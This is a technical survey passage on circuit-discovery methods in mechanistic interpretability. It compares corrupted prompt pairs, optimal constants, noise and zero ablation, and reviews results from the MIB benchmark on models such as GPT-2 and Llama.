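The most common complaint about corrupted prompts is the work of designing them. Li and Janson point out that a corrupted prompt usually has to match the clean one at all but a few tokens, and that each new task needs its own way of removing the relevant information. They doubt that suitable pairs exist for some behaviours, especially general ones. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, likewise object to redesigning corrupted activations for every task. *Beyond Patching* adds that the circuit depends on the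 chosen contrast, so a finding about the model may partly reflect the choice of prompts.

The best reply is that designing a pair forces the experimenter to specify which difference the circuit should explain. A method without pairs still needs a set of prompts, which also affects the result. Pairs are also easy to make when a task has a template that can be refilled at random. The complaint is stronger for behaviours without a template, but researchers have mostly tested the alternatives on tasks with templates too.

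Pairs also hide whatever the two prompts share. Li and Janson object that a corrupted activation depends on the clean prompt, so a part that the mask has removed may still supply useful information about that prompt. They call this partial ablation, as opposed to total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the prompt. Defenders of pairs can answer that a pair isolates one feature by keeping the shared information, and that a second kind of pair can expose what the first kind hides.

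Finally, a pair can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. If Mary gives the drink in the corrupted prompt, the activations that replace the removed parts tend to raise John's score. A part may then seem important only because its replacement favors John. A corrupted prompt that removes the answer, such as the one with Katie, largely avoids this problem.

### The constant that does least harm

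Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that a part carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or create a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They want a part's importance to reflect deletion alone.

Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's prompts:

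$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x) \parallel P_a(x)\big)\right]$$

Here P(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, and $P_a(x)$ is its prediction when the part's activation is set to a. No total ablation can do less damage than the best constant. If a replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected damage is the average damage from the constants it might draw, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

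In an invented example, suppose a part outputs +1 when Mary is the right answer and −1 when John is, each half the time, and the model gives the right name 88% probability. Replacing the part's output with the value from a corrupted prompt that flips the answer makes the model give the wrong name 88%, for a KL divergence of 1.52. A value from a random prompt is right half the time, so the average divergence is 0.76. The best constant replacement is 0, which gives each name 50% and a divergence of 0.33. In Li and Janson's terms, the flipped value's divergence of 1.52 consists of 0.33 from deletion and about 1.2 from spoofing.

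The best constants depend on which other parts are missing, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every edge it tests. A trained mask can learn them along the way. Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), does this as follows:

1. Give each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit, and each node a constant that starts at its average activation. All removed edges from a node carry the same constant.
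2. In each step, draw a mask value α for every edge. With probability θ(1 − θ), α is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1, and a higher θ makes 1 more likely.
3. Send α times the current activation plus 1 − α times the constant along the edge.
4. Adjust the constants by gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence. Adjust θ with the gradients from the intermediate draws, plus a penalty on the circuit's size.

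At θ = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are intermediate, but at θ = 0.9 only 9% are. Most of the method's gradients therefore come from edges whose place in the circuit is still uncertain.

UGS also works with corrupted values. On IOI, it found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.22. ACDC needed about twice as many edges for a similar KL divergence. On both IOI and GT, UGS did better than hard-concrete masks over edges, the kind of mask Edge Pruning uses.

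With 1,000 edges on IOI, optimal constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than corrupted values did. Their advantage over zeros, averages and random draws follows from the proof, so it is little evidence about the circuits. The proof does not cover corrupted values, which can leak information about the prompt. Constants still did better, which is evidence that corrupted values do some harm beyond deleting information.

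One objection is that a trained constant can perform part of the task. On GT, for example, a constant that makes late end years more likely would help on most prompts, so the circuit could leave out the parts that normally do this. Li and Janson can reply that a constant supplies only what the prompts have in common, which doesn't include the start year of a particular prompt.

Li and Janson also compared their circuits with the manual ones. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence 29% lower than the manual circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on GT. With the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the manual ones had a KL divergence 70% to 85% lower. Li and Janson infer that the manual circuits are close to optimal and that the other replacements make them look worse than they are. This is plausible, but it supports optimal ablation only if the manual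 circuits are nearly right.

### Noise and the information bottleneck

Bian and colleagues replace activations with noise:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of part i, and $\lambda_i$ is its mask value. Meng and colleagues chose a noise level themselves, but this method gives the noise the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the part's activations over the current batch of prompts. A second version of the method applies the same mixture to edges.

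The training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what predicts a target. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For a model G with output Y, the ideal circuit C minimises

$$-I(Y;C) + \beta\, I(G;C)$$

The first term rewards a circuit that predicts the model's output, and the second penalises it for retaining anything else. Neither term can be calculated exactly for a language model, so Bian and colleagues derive bounds, which lead to the loss

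$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y \parallel Y_C) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda_i} - \lambda_i + \frac{\lambda_i^2}{2}\left(1+z_i^2\right)\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean. This is a simplified form of the result in their appendix. The condensed formula in the main text requires the logarithm of a negative number.

The bracketed term determines the penalty for keeping a part. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, the penalty is 0 at λ = 0, 0.44 at λ = 0.5 and 2.2 at λ = 0.9. It grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so training never keeps a part completely clean. After training, the method ranks the parts by λ, and the researcher chooses how many to keep.

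Bian and colleagues compared IBCircuit with subnetwork probing, ACDC and attribution patching, but not with Edge Pruning. With attention heads as nodes, IBCircuit matched the manual IOI circuit better than the other methods did, and its small circuits had a larger logit difference. On GT, ACDC did better than IBCircuit when circuits had fewer than about 70 heads, and about equally well when they had more. They suspect that GT is harder for their method because it has many right answers. When the methods selected edges instead of heads, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. On GT, its KL divergence stayed below 0.15 even for very sparse circuits. It also had a larger logit difference than EAP on IOI in GPT-2 XL, with 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million edges kept.

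All of these tests used corrupted prompts. Bian and colleagues trained the mask with noise, but in the tests they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from prompts with other names or with start years ending in 01. Their method therefore still needs pairs for evaluation, though not for training. This also makes the test stricter, because the circuits had to work with a replacement not used in training.

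Noise can also spoof the model. One head's noise may resemble the signal for Mary while another's resembles the signal for John, a combination no prompt would produce. But the noise changes with every draw, so over many steps it does not push the model toward one wrong answer, the way a fixed pair can.

### Zeroing edges and weights

Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, sets removed parts to zero. They reject the argument that zeros take the model too far from its normal range, and regard a circuit's failure under zero ablation as a fault in the circuit. DiscoGP masks individual weights as well as edges, so it can prune inside a head and also cut the head's connections.

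The loss has three parts:

$$-\log p_C(\hat{y}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_c}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{\bar{C}}(y_k) \;+\; \lambda_s S$$

The first loss term rewards the circuit C for giving the full model's preferred answer $\hat{y}$. The second is lowest when the complement $\bar{C}$, the model without the circuit, gives all K possible answers the same probability. The third penalises S, the density of the remaining weights and edges.

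The second term rewards completeness, unlike the losses used by Bhaskar and colleagues and by Ahmad and colleagues. Because the complement has to fail at the task, the loss favours keeping both heads in the circuit when two are redundant.

DiscoGP keeps its masks at exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs and treats them as continuous only when calculating gradients. It therefore doesn't need to round them after training, a step that could change the circuit.

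Yu and colleagues tested circuits on IOI, grammatical agreement and factual questions such as the capital of Canada. The table shows the circuit's accuracy when everything outside it is set to zero, and the accuracy of its complement.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Circuit | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
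| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Facts | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Facts | DiscoGP | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

DiscoGP also removed about 97% to 98% of the weights. The scores show that ACDC's circuits cannot work alone, but ACDC selects edges to work when the other edges carry corrupted activations rather than zeros.

The perfect IOI score also doesn't show that the circuit detects repeated names. Yu and colleagues say they used only "BABA" templates, in which the first name mentioned is the one that repeats, for example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is always the second name, so a circuit could score 100% by always choosing that name. Pairing this prompt with one in which Mary gives the drink would expose the shortcut, because the right answer becomes John while the order of the first two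 names stays the same.

The next table shows what each replacement removes if the corrupted prompt changes only the giver's name. "Stays" means the replacement still contains the information.

| Replacement | That a name comes next (same on all prompts) | Which two names come first (same within a pair) | Which name repeats (differs within a pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | stays | stays | goes |
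| Optimal constant | stays | goes | goes |
| Matched noise | stays | goes | goes |
| Zero | goes | goes | goes |

Replacing activations with a constant or matched noise can therefore reveal parts that carry information about which names are available, which this pair would miss. Neither method can reveal a part whose activation is the same on every prompt, because the replacement then equals the original. Replacing the activation with zeros can reveal such a part, but it shows only that the model depends on the part for something, while a pair can show which difference between two prompts a part carries.

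### How many dissimilar circuits are enough?

Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP's loss, with masks on edges only, to look for circuits with little in common. They added a penalty for reusing edges and found two IOI circuits that overlapped by 4.1%. They repeated this for grammatical agreement and the docstring task. The two circuits for each dataset overlapped by 4.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit had at least 91% accuracy.

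They describe these overlaps as close to chance, but the IOI circuits share 96 edges, whereas two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

They then ran 20 searches per task. For IOI, the circuits had about 930 to 990 edges on average.

| IOI searches | Edges in at least one circuit | Edges in all 20 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 6,560 | 20 | 99.95% |
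| With overlap penalty | 7,382 | 11 | 99.59% |

The circuits seem to have a small common core and many interchangeable additions, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on one. Eleven edges appeared in every circuit despite the penalty, whereas 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The model got more than 90% of IOI prompts right with only those 11 edges and was close to guessing without them.

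A core would also explain why accuracy falls to 46% when circuit A is removed from the model, even though more than 92% of circuit B's edges remain. If B were an independent mechanism, the rest of the model should still be able to do the task. Either the edges B shares with A are essential, or B works only when the edges outside it are gone.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single path from the embeddings through the first MLP and the value input of head 10.7 to the output. This path ranks the right name first on 86.7% of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a "negative" head, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. Without its query and key edges, the head should attend equally to all tokens and so lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, which would be enough to pick the right name. In the intact model,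 this head mainly lowers the right name's score, so the three-edge circuit may be one of the new solutions that Haider and colleagues warn about.

The evidence on whether the model needs these three edges is mixed. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so it is unclear why removing a second lowers accuracy so much, and Chen and colleagues don't explain it. Removing all three from the IOI circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded the three edges found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Such searches still found good circuits for each name order separately, and Chen and colleagues infer that the core isn't essential. But with a fixed order, the right name is always in the same place, so these circuits may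 be solving an easier task.

They also argue theoretically that if each edge adds its own contribution to the logits, many different subsets of tens of thousands of edges will have nearly the same total. The model's answer stays the same as long as no logit moves by half the margin between the best and second-best answers. The proof assumes that the model is locally linear and leaves out its normalisation layers. Limiting the logit changes in this way would also keep the KL divergence below the margin, which averages at most about 3.5 on IOI. The proof therefore does not cover circuits such as the DiscoGP one, whose KL divergence Haider and colleagues measured at 6.687.

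Despite these doubts, a single successful search shows only that the chosen edges are sufficient under one replacement and one measure of success. It does not establish that the circuit is the model's only one for the task. To claim more, a researcher should search again with an overlap penalty, report which edges recur, and test those edges in the intact model. This also applies to paired masks, although the circuits Chen and colleagues found with corrupted values and KL divergence overlapped much more.

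### Ranking parts by their gradients

*Beyond Patching* avoids the random starts of a trained mask. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), ranks heads and MLP matrices by how the task loss responds to small changes in their weights:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the loss for each paraphrase, and average the five gradients.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. In each block, use SVD to find the main directions of the 100 averaged gradients, enough to account for 95% of their squared size.
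3. Score each head or matrix by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply this by the block's consistency.

Consistency is the length of the average gradient after scaling each prompt's gradient $g_i$ to length 1:

$$\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right\|$$

Consistency is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, 0.71 for two gradients at right angles, and 0 if they cancel out. It therefore measures whether different prompts pull a block's weights in the same direction. In the paper, "consistent" circuit discovery means that the method finds the same circuit when someone rewords the prompts, which this number does not measure. All heads in a layer have the same consistency, so their order depends only on their shares.

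SCA ranks heads without corrupted prompts, but its loss compares right answers with wrong ones, so someone has to specify the wrong answers. The main test does use clean and corrupted pairs. It corrupts the top-ranked heads and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. The paraphrases also take design work. A language model drafted the templates, and the researchers checked them against a list of rules, one of which requires the clean and corrupted versions of each paraphrase to differ only where the original pair does.

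SCA, which ranks heads without using corrupted activations, did about as well as EAP and its variants on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On four of those tasks, it did better among the top ten heads. On IOI, its top ten heads all belonged to the manual circuit, as did those of EAP-IG.

The gradients still depend considerably on wording. On IOI, the distance between the gradients of two paraphrases was on average 57% of the distance between the averaged gradients of different prompts. For a task about the colours of objects, it was 81%. Averaging over five paraphrases reduces this variation but is unlikely to remove it.

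SCA can also compare tasks directly. It identified nine heads in the first three layers that contribute to all 12 tasks in the study. Comparing clean and corrupted prompts could easily miss such heads, because much of what they do may be the same on both.

However, a high rank does not show what information a head carries or whether a set of heads is enough for the task. A head's score covers only its value and output weights, so it does not directly measure the importance of the QK matrix. *Beyond Patching* describes SCA as a complement to pairs and suggests using its directions to decide where to patch.

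## Paired and unpaired methods on a shared benchmark

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods compared, each with its own prompts and measures. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same tasks, models, corrupted prompts and scores. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding single variables inside an activation. In the circuit track, replacing activations with corrupted values works clearly better than replacing them with averages or trained constants, but the test also inserts corrupted values, which may favor that method.

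### Tasks, models and fixed pairs

The circuit track uses IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions split into an easy set and a challenging set. The prompt states the colour, so the colour questions test only whether a model can pick the right letter. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task (GPT-2 small gets 6% of the colour questions right), and the results cover 11 combinations of model and task.

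Every clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. For IOI, the partner is the version with a third name, such as Katie. The arithmetic pairs change both numbers, and the multiple-choice pairs change the order of the options or their letters. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs because they think the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Their dataset has eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt, but the circuit track uses only one.

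### How a circuit gets its score

The score starts from the logit difference m between the right answer to the clean prompt and a wrong one, normally the right answer to the corrupted prompt. A circuit C is then compared with the full model N and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every part has its corrupted value:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}$$

A circuit with f = 0 recovers nothing, and one with f = 1 favors the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

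Here is an invented example with only four sizes, in which the full model's logit difference is 4:

| Edges kept | Method A, logit difference | Method A, f | Method B, logit difference | Method B, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Method A's f averages 1.25 between 10% and 50%, a width of 0.4, which adds 0.5 to its CPR. Over the whole range, CPR is 1.175 for A and 0.95 for B, and CMD is 0.275 for A and 0.05 for B. A has the higher CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more than the model does. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help with a task and CMD for explaining what the model does, so CMD is closer to faithfulness as defined earlier.

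Small circuits have very little effect on either score. Sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of the area, and sizes below 1% make up less than a hundredth. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% on, its CMD would be only 0.03.

The benchmark also counts a node as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. Attribution patching over neurons has a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for EAP. Masks over nodes or singular directions would probably score poorly for the same reason.

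### One attribution method, three replacements

EAP can use any replacement value, and Mueller and colleagues ran it with corrupted values, averages and trained constants. The table gives the CMD on the public test set, where random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

| Task | Model | Corrupted values | Averages | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
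| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | – |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | – |
| Colour questions | Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Colour questions | Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | – |
| Colour questions | Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | – |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | – |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.28 | – |
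| Science, challenging | Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | – |

Corrupted values score best in every row, though some of the gaps are small. On the private test set, trained constants do slightly better than corrupted values on Qwen's colour questions (0.11 against 0.12), and averages do slightly better on Llama's easy science questions (0.19 against 0.20). Each colour test has only 50 questions, and EAP's score for Qwen with corrupted values rose from 0.07 to 0.12 between the two sets, so small differences on the colour tests mean little.

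The results are less uniform for CPR. On IOI, averages score higher than corrupted values in Llama (0.98 against 0.85) and in Qwen (0.71 against 0.26, which is about what random circuits score).

Mueller and colleagues also used a weaker version of optimal ablation than Li and Janson's. To save compute, they trained each part's constant in advance, with the rest of the model intact, whereas Li and Janson train the constants together with the mask. The three results for constants are therefore not a fair test of Li and Janson's method.

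The larger problem is that all these tests use corrupted values for the edges outside the circuit. EAP with corrupted values gives a score of 0 to edges whose activations are the same in both runs, as they are at the first mentions of the names in IOI. EAP with averages may rank such edges highly, because their activations differ from the average. But adding them to the circuit cannot improve its score, since the test would insert the same values anyway, and it leaves less room for other edges.

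Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted values to do better, partly because the search then resembles the test and partly because the pairs isolate the distinction of interest. Their table cannot separate these two reasons, but testing the circuits from all three searches under all three replacements could. A mismatch between search and test does not always lead to poor results, since Bian and colleagues' masks, trained with noise, also did well when tested with corrupted values.

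Information flow routes, which uses no corrupted prompts or interventions, did much worse. It ranks an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. Its CMD on IOI is 0.42 in GPT-2 small and worse than that of random circuits in Gemma and Llama.

### A model with a known circuit

The benchmark includes one model whose correct circuit is known. Following the earlier InterpBench project, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer with six layers of four heads each to do IOI through a simplified circuit that they specified. They scored each method's ranking of the edges by AUC, as Conmy and colleagues did with the manual circuits. This scoring uses no replacement values, so it does not favour any particular choice of them.

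| Method | Replacement | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Averages | 0.78 |
| EAP | Trained constants | 0.77 |
| EAP | Corrupted values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Corrupted values | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Corrupted values | 0.81 |
| UGS (trained mask) | Corrupted values | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.71 |

The "inputs" version of EAP-IG interpolates only the embeddings between the two runs, and the "activations" version interpolates the activations in each layer.

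Corrupted values no longer have a large advantage. EAP does slightly better with averages and constants, and information flow routes ties with a version of EAP-IG that is among the best methods by CMD. This supports the suspicion that the main test favours methods that use corrupted values, but one of those methods still scores highest.

The scores are not precise enough to rank the replacements. The random baseline scored 0.44 instead of about 0.5, and that difference is larger than the 0.05 gap between averages and corrupted values. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching generally suffered from using fewer examples, but noise alone should move a score towards 0.5 rather than far below it.

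When the circuit is known, researchers can check whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. They can also find omissions that a sufficiency test would miss, such as one of two redundant edges. However, a small model trained to do one task through one prescribed circuit probably lacks most of the overlapping circuits and backups of a language model. The compiled Tracr models have the same limitation, and unpaired replacements also did better in them. These results give reason to doubt that corrupted values are always best, but they don't show which replacement is best in GPT-2 or Llama.

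### Trained masks and attribution scores

The original benchmark includes one method that trains a mask over edges, Li and Janson's UGS, and runs it with corrupted values instead of constants. UGS needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on GPT-2 small and Qwen. Arad and colleagues summarise the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition on the same benchmark, and the table adds two of its entries. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR.

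| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

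The trained mask's CMD is about as good as EAP-IG's on IOI and clearly worse on the colour questions, which have only 110 training examples. Its CPR on the colour questions is 1.17, so its circuits mostly err by preferring the right answer too strongly. Its CPR on IOI is close to 1, as it should be for a mask trained to match the model. Other methods get higher values with circuits that overshoot.

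EAP-IG is the best method overall, and it uses much less memory, so it runs on all 11 combinations. In Llama, its inputs version has a CMD ranging from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the challenging science questions, where plain EAP does better.

These results and the apparently conflicting ones from Bhaskar and colleagues, whose masks matched GPT-2 small's output far better than EAP did, can both be true because the evaluations differ. Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits with about 3.4% of the edges and used KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. MIB's score gives such small circuits almost no weight and depends on only two answers.

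### What the shared task added

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's mask parameters, and also averaged the result with three kinds of attribution score. Training the mask gave almost the same CMD as EAP-IG alone. The average had the highest CPR in all three columns, but it had an advantage in CMD only on the colour questions.

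Arad and colleagues describe all the scores in their comparison as private-set results, but their baseline scores match the public-set results in *MIB*. For example, they list EAP at 0.07 for Qwen on the colour questions, which is its public score, while its private score was 0.12. Differences of a few hundredths between submissions and baselines are therefore not reliable.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They found that 9.1% of the edges with a nonzero score on IOI in GPT-2 small scored positive in some samples of prompts and negative in others. They tried filtering out these edges, reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and using integer programming to find the connected set with the highest total score.

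The combination Nikankin and colleagues chose for CMD improved four of six results by less than 0.003 each and made the other two worse by up to 0.010. In early experiments, integer programming achieved much higher total scores than the usual greedy selection, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the scores themselves are the weak point. This fits the earlier objection that EAP-IG scores each edge without accounting for which others will be missing.

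How a researcher builds the circuit can matter more than these refinements. Their EAP-IG baseline for Qwen's colour questions, built with greedy selection, has a CMD of 0.18. Mueller and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges instead and report 0.08.

The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output. On IOI, their method reached a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the most studied model, but did much worse in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

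Shao and colleagues (2026) also report CPR for their transfer experiments, but they count the share of nodes kept rather than the share of edges, so only the low end of the scale is easy to compare. Random circuits in MIB score about 0.25 to 0.32, close to the score of Shao and colleagues' untrained matrix.

### Locating a variable inside an activation

In the second track, a researcher proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as the position of the correct option in a list. A method then selects the features of one activation that should carry this variable. The benchmark swaps these features between two prompts and counts how often the model gives the output that the variable predicts. All the methods except the whole-vector baseline train on pairs, so this track compares ways of dividing up an activation rather than the effects of paired and unpaired training.

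The table shows the percentage of predicted outputs in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. It compares DAS, which learns its own axes, with DBM masks over neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

| Variable | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, principal components | DBM, SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right colour | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
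| Letter of the right colour | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS does best on every variable, and a mask over plain neurons beats masks over principal components and SAE features. The SAE results may understate how good the features are. An SAE does not reproduce an activation perfectly, and the benchmark adds the clean prompt's reconstruction error back after each swap, so the swap leaves any information in that error unchanged. The masks also had no sparsity penalty, so the scores don't measure how few features would be enough.

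The carried 1 in addition shows how a pair can produce a false success. If the clean sum is 17 + 75 = 92 and the corrupted one is 11 + 71 = 82, transferring only the missing carry should change the answer to 82, but so would transferring the finished tens digit. On such pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers. With randomly chosen sums, such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, transferring the carry gives 32, while transferring the tens digit gives 72. DAS failed completely on the random sums, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it had probably found the tens digit in the earlier pairs.

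The nonlinear extension of DAS mentioned earlier was Hirlimann and colleagues' entry in the shared task. Besides the gain for countries, a simple version raised the average score in Llama from 75% to 84% for continents and from 63% to 72% for languages, and a more flexible version did about equally well. On the carried 1, the simple version scored 53%, one point below ordinary DAS, and so showed no sign of the invented variables that Arad and colleagues warn about. Their warning applies most to the more flexible version, but the team submitted no carry result for it.

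## How the choice of corrupted prompt changes the circuit

The circuit track of MIB pairs each clean prompt with only one corrupted prompt, so its scores can't be used to measure how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters. Other researchers have compared corruptions directly, or repeated the same search with different words in the prompts. The corruption clearly affects which parts of a model a search finds, but it is harder to tell whether two different circuits carry out different computations or just contain different parts of the same one.

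### Noise and replaced tokens

Zhang and Nanda ran the same patching experiments with two kinds of corruption. One adds Gaussian noise, and the other replaces tokens, for example to turn a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum.

One paper studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring the clean activations of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' earlier results. With replaced tokens, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many MLPs were restored together. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, the peaks were instead up to four times sharper with replaced tokens. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result.

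On IOI, a head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of each type were detected in GPT-2 small when the metric was the probability of the correct name.

| Role of the heads in the manual circuit | Replaced token | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Signal which name to avoid | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
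| Copy the right name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Work against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

For GT, each corruption yielded five helpful heads when measured by logit difference, and three of these were the same, so Zhang and Nanda's description of the two sets as mostly disjoint is too strong for that measure. The heads found with replaced tokens fit earlier GT circuits better, but some agreement was likely because the earlier researchers had also used start years ending in 01.

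The corruption also limits what a measure can detect. On clean IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 48%. This falls to 13% when noise hides the second mention of the giver, and to 3% when the other name replaces that mention. After the replacement, restoring a head that reduces the right name's probability can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, barely more than the 2.7 points needed for detection. Probability therefore missed one of the two "negative" heads. The logit difference has no lower limit and detected both.

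### Answer keys depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues (2024) found a similar sensitivity in tests of finished circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues' finding that changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Miller and colleagues also explained why corrupted values had done so badly on the compiled Tracr programs. Conmy and colleagues' answer key listed the edges a program needs when everything else is set to zero. Some of those edges carry the same information for every input, so a search with corrupted values drops them. Miller and colleagues made a new key using corrupted values and changed subnetwork probing to ablate edges instead of nodes. Both subnetwork probing and ACDC then recovered the new key perfectly. The earlier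 low scores therefore mostly reflect a mismatch between the search and the key, and are not good evidence that using corrupted values makes a search less accurate.

### One prompt, three corruptions

A corruption selects part of a computation. The table illustrates this by comparing the clean IOI prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with three corrupted versions. Mary gives the drink in the first version, and Katie gives it in the second. In the third, John still gives it, but Alice and Bob went to the store.

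| What the prompt determines | Clean | Mary gives | Katie gives | Alice and Bob went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name should come next | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Names mentioned first | Mary, John | Mary, John | Mary, John | Alice, Bob |
| Does a name repeat? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Which name repeats? | John | Mary | none | none |

Comparing activations within a pair can't isolate computation that both prompts share, so none of the three pairs can be used to find how the model determines that a name should come next. The first two pairs also can't be used to find how the model stores the names when they first appear.

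The difference between the Mary and Katie versions is easiest to see in an invented model. Let r be 1 if a name repeats and 0 otherwise. Let p be +1 if John repeats, −1 if Mary repeats and 0 if neither does. Suppose the model's logit for Mary exceeds its logit for John by 3rp.

On the clean prompt, r and p are both 1 and the logit difference is 3. In the Mary version, r is still 1 and p is −1. A mask can close r without loss because its corrupted value is the same as its clean value, so the circuit contains only p. In the Katie version, both are 0, and closing either one reduces the logit difference to 0, so the mask has to keep both. The model is the same in both cases, but only the Katie circuit includes r, the part that detects repetition.

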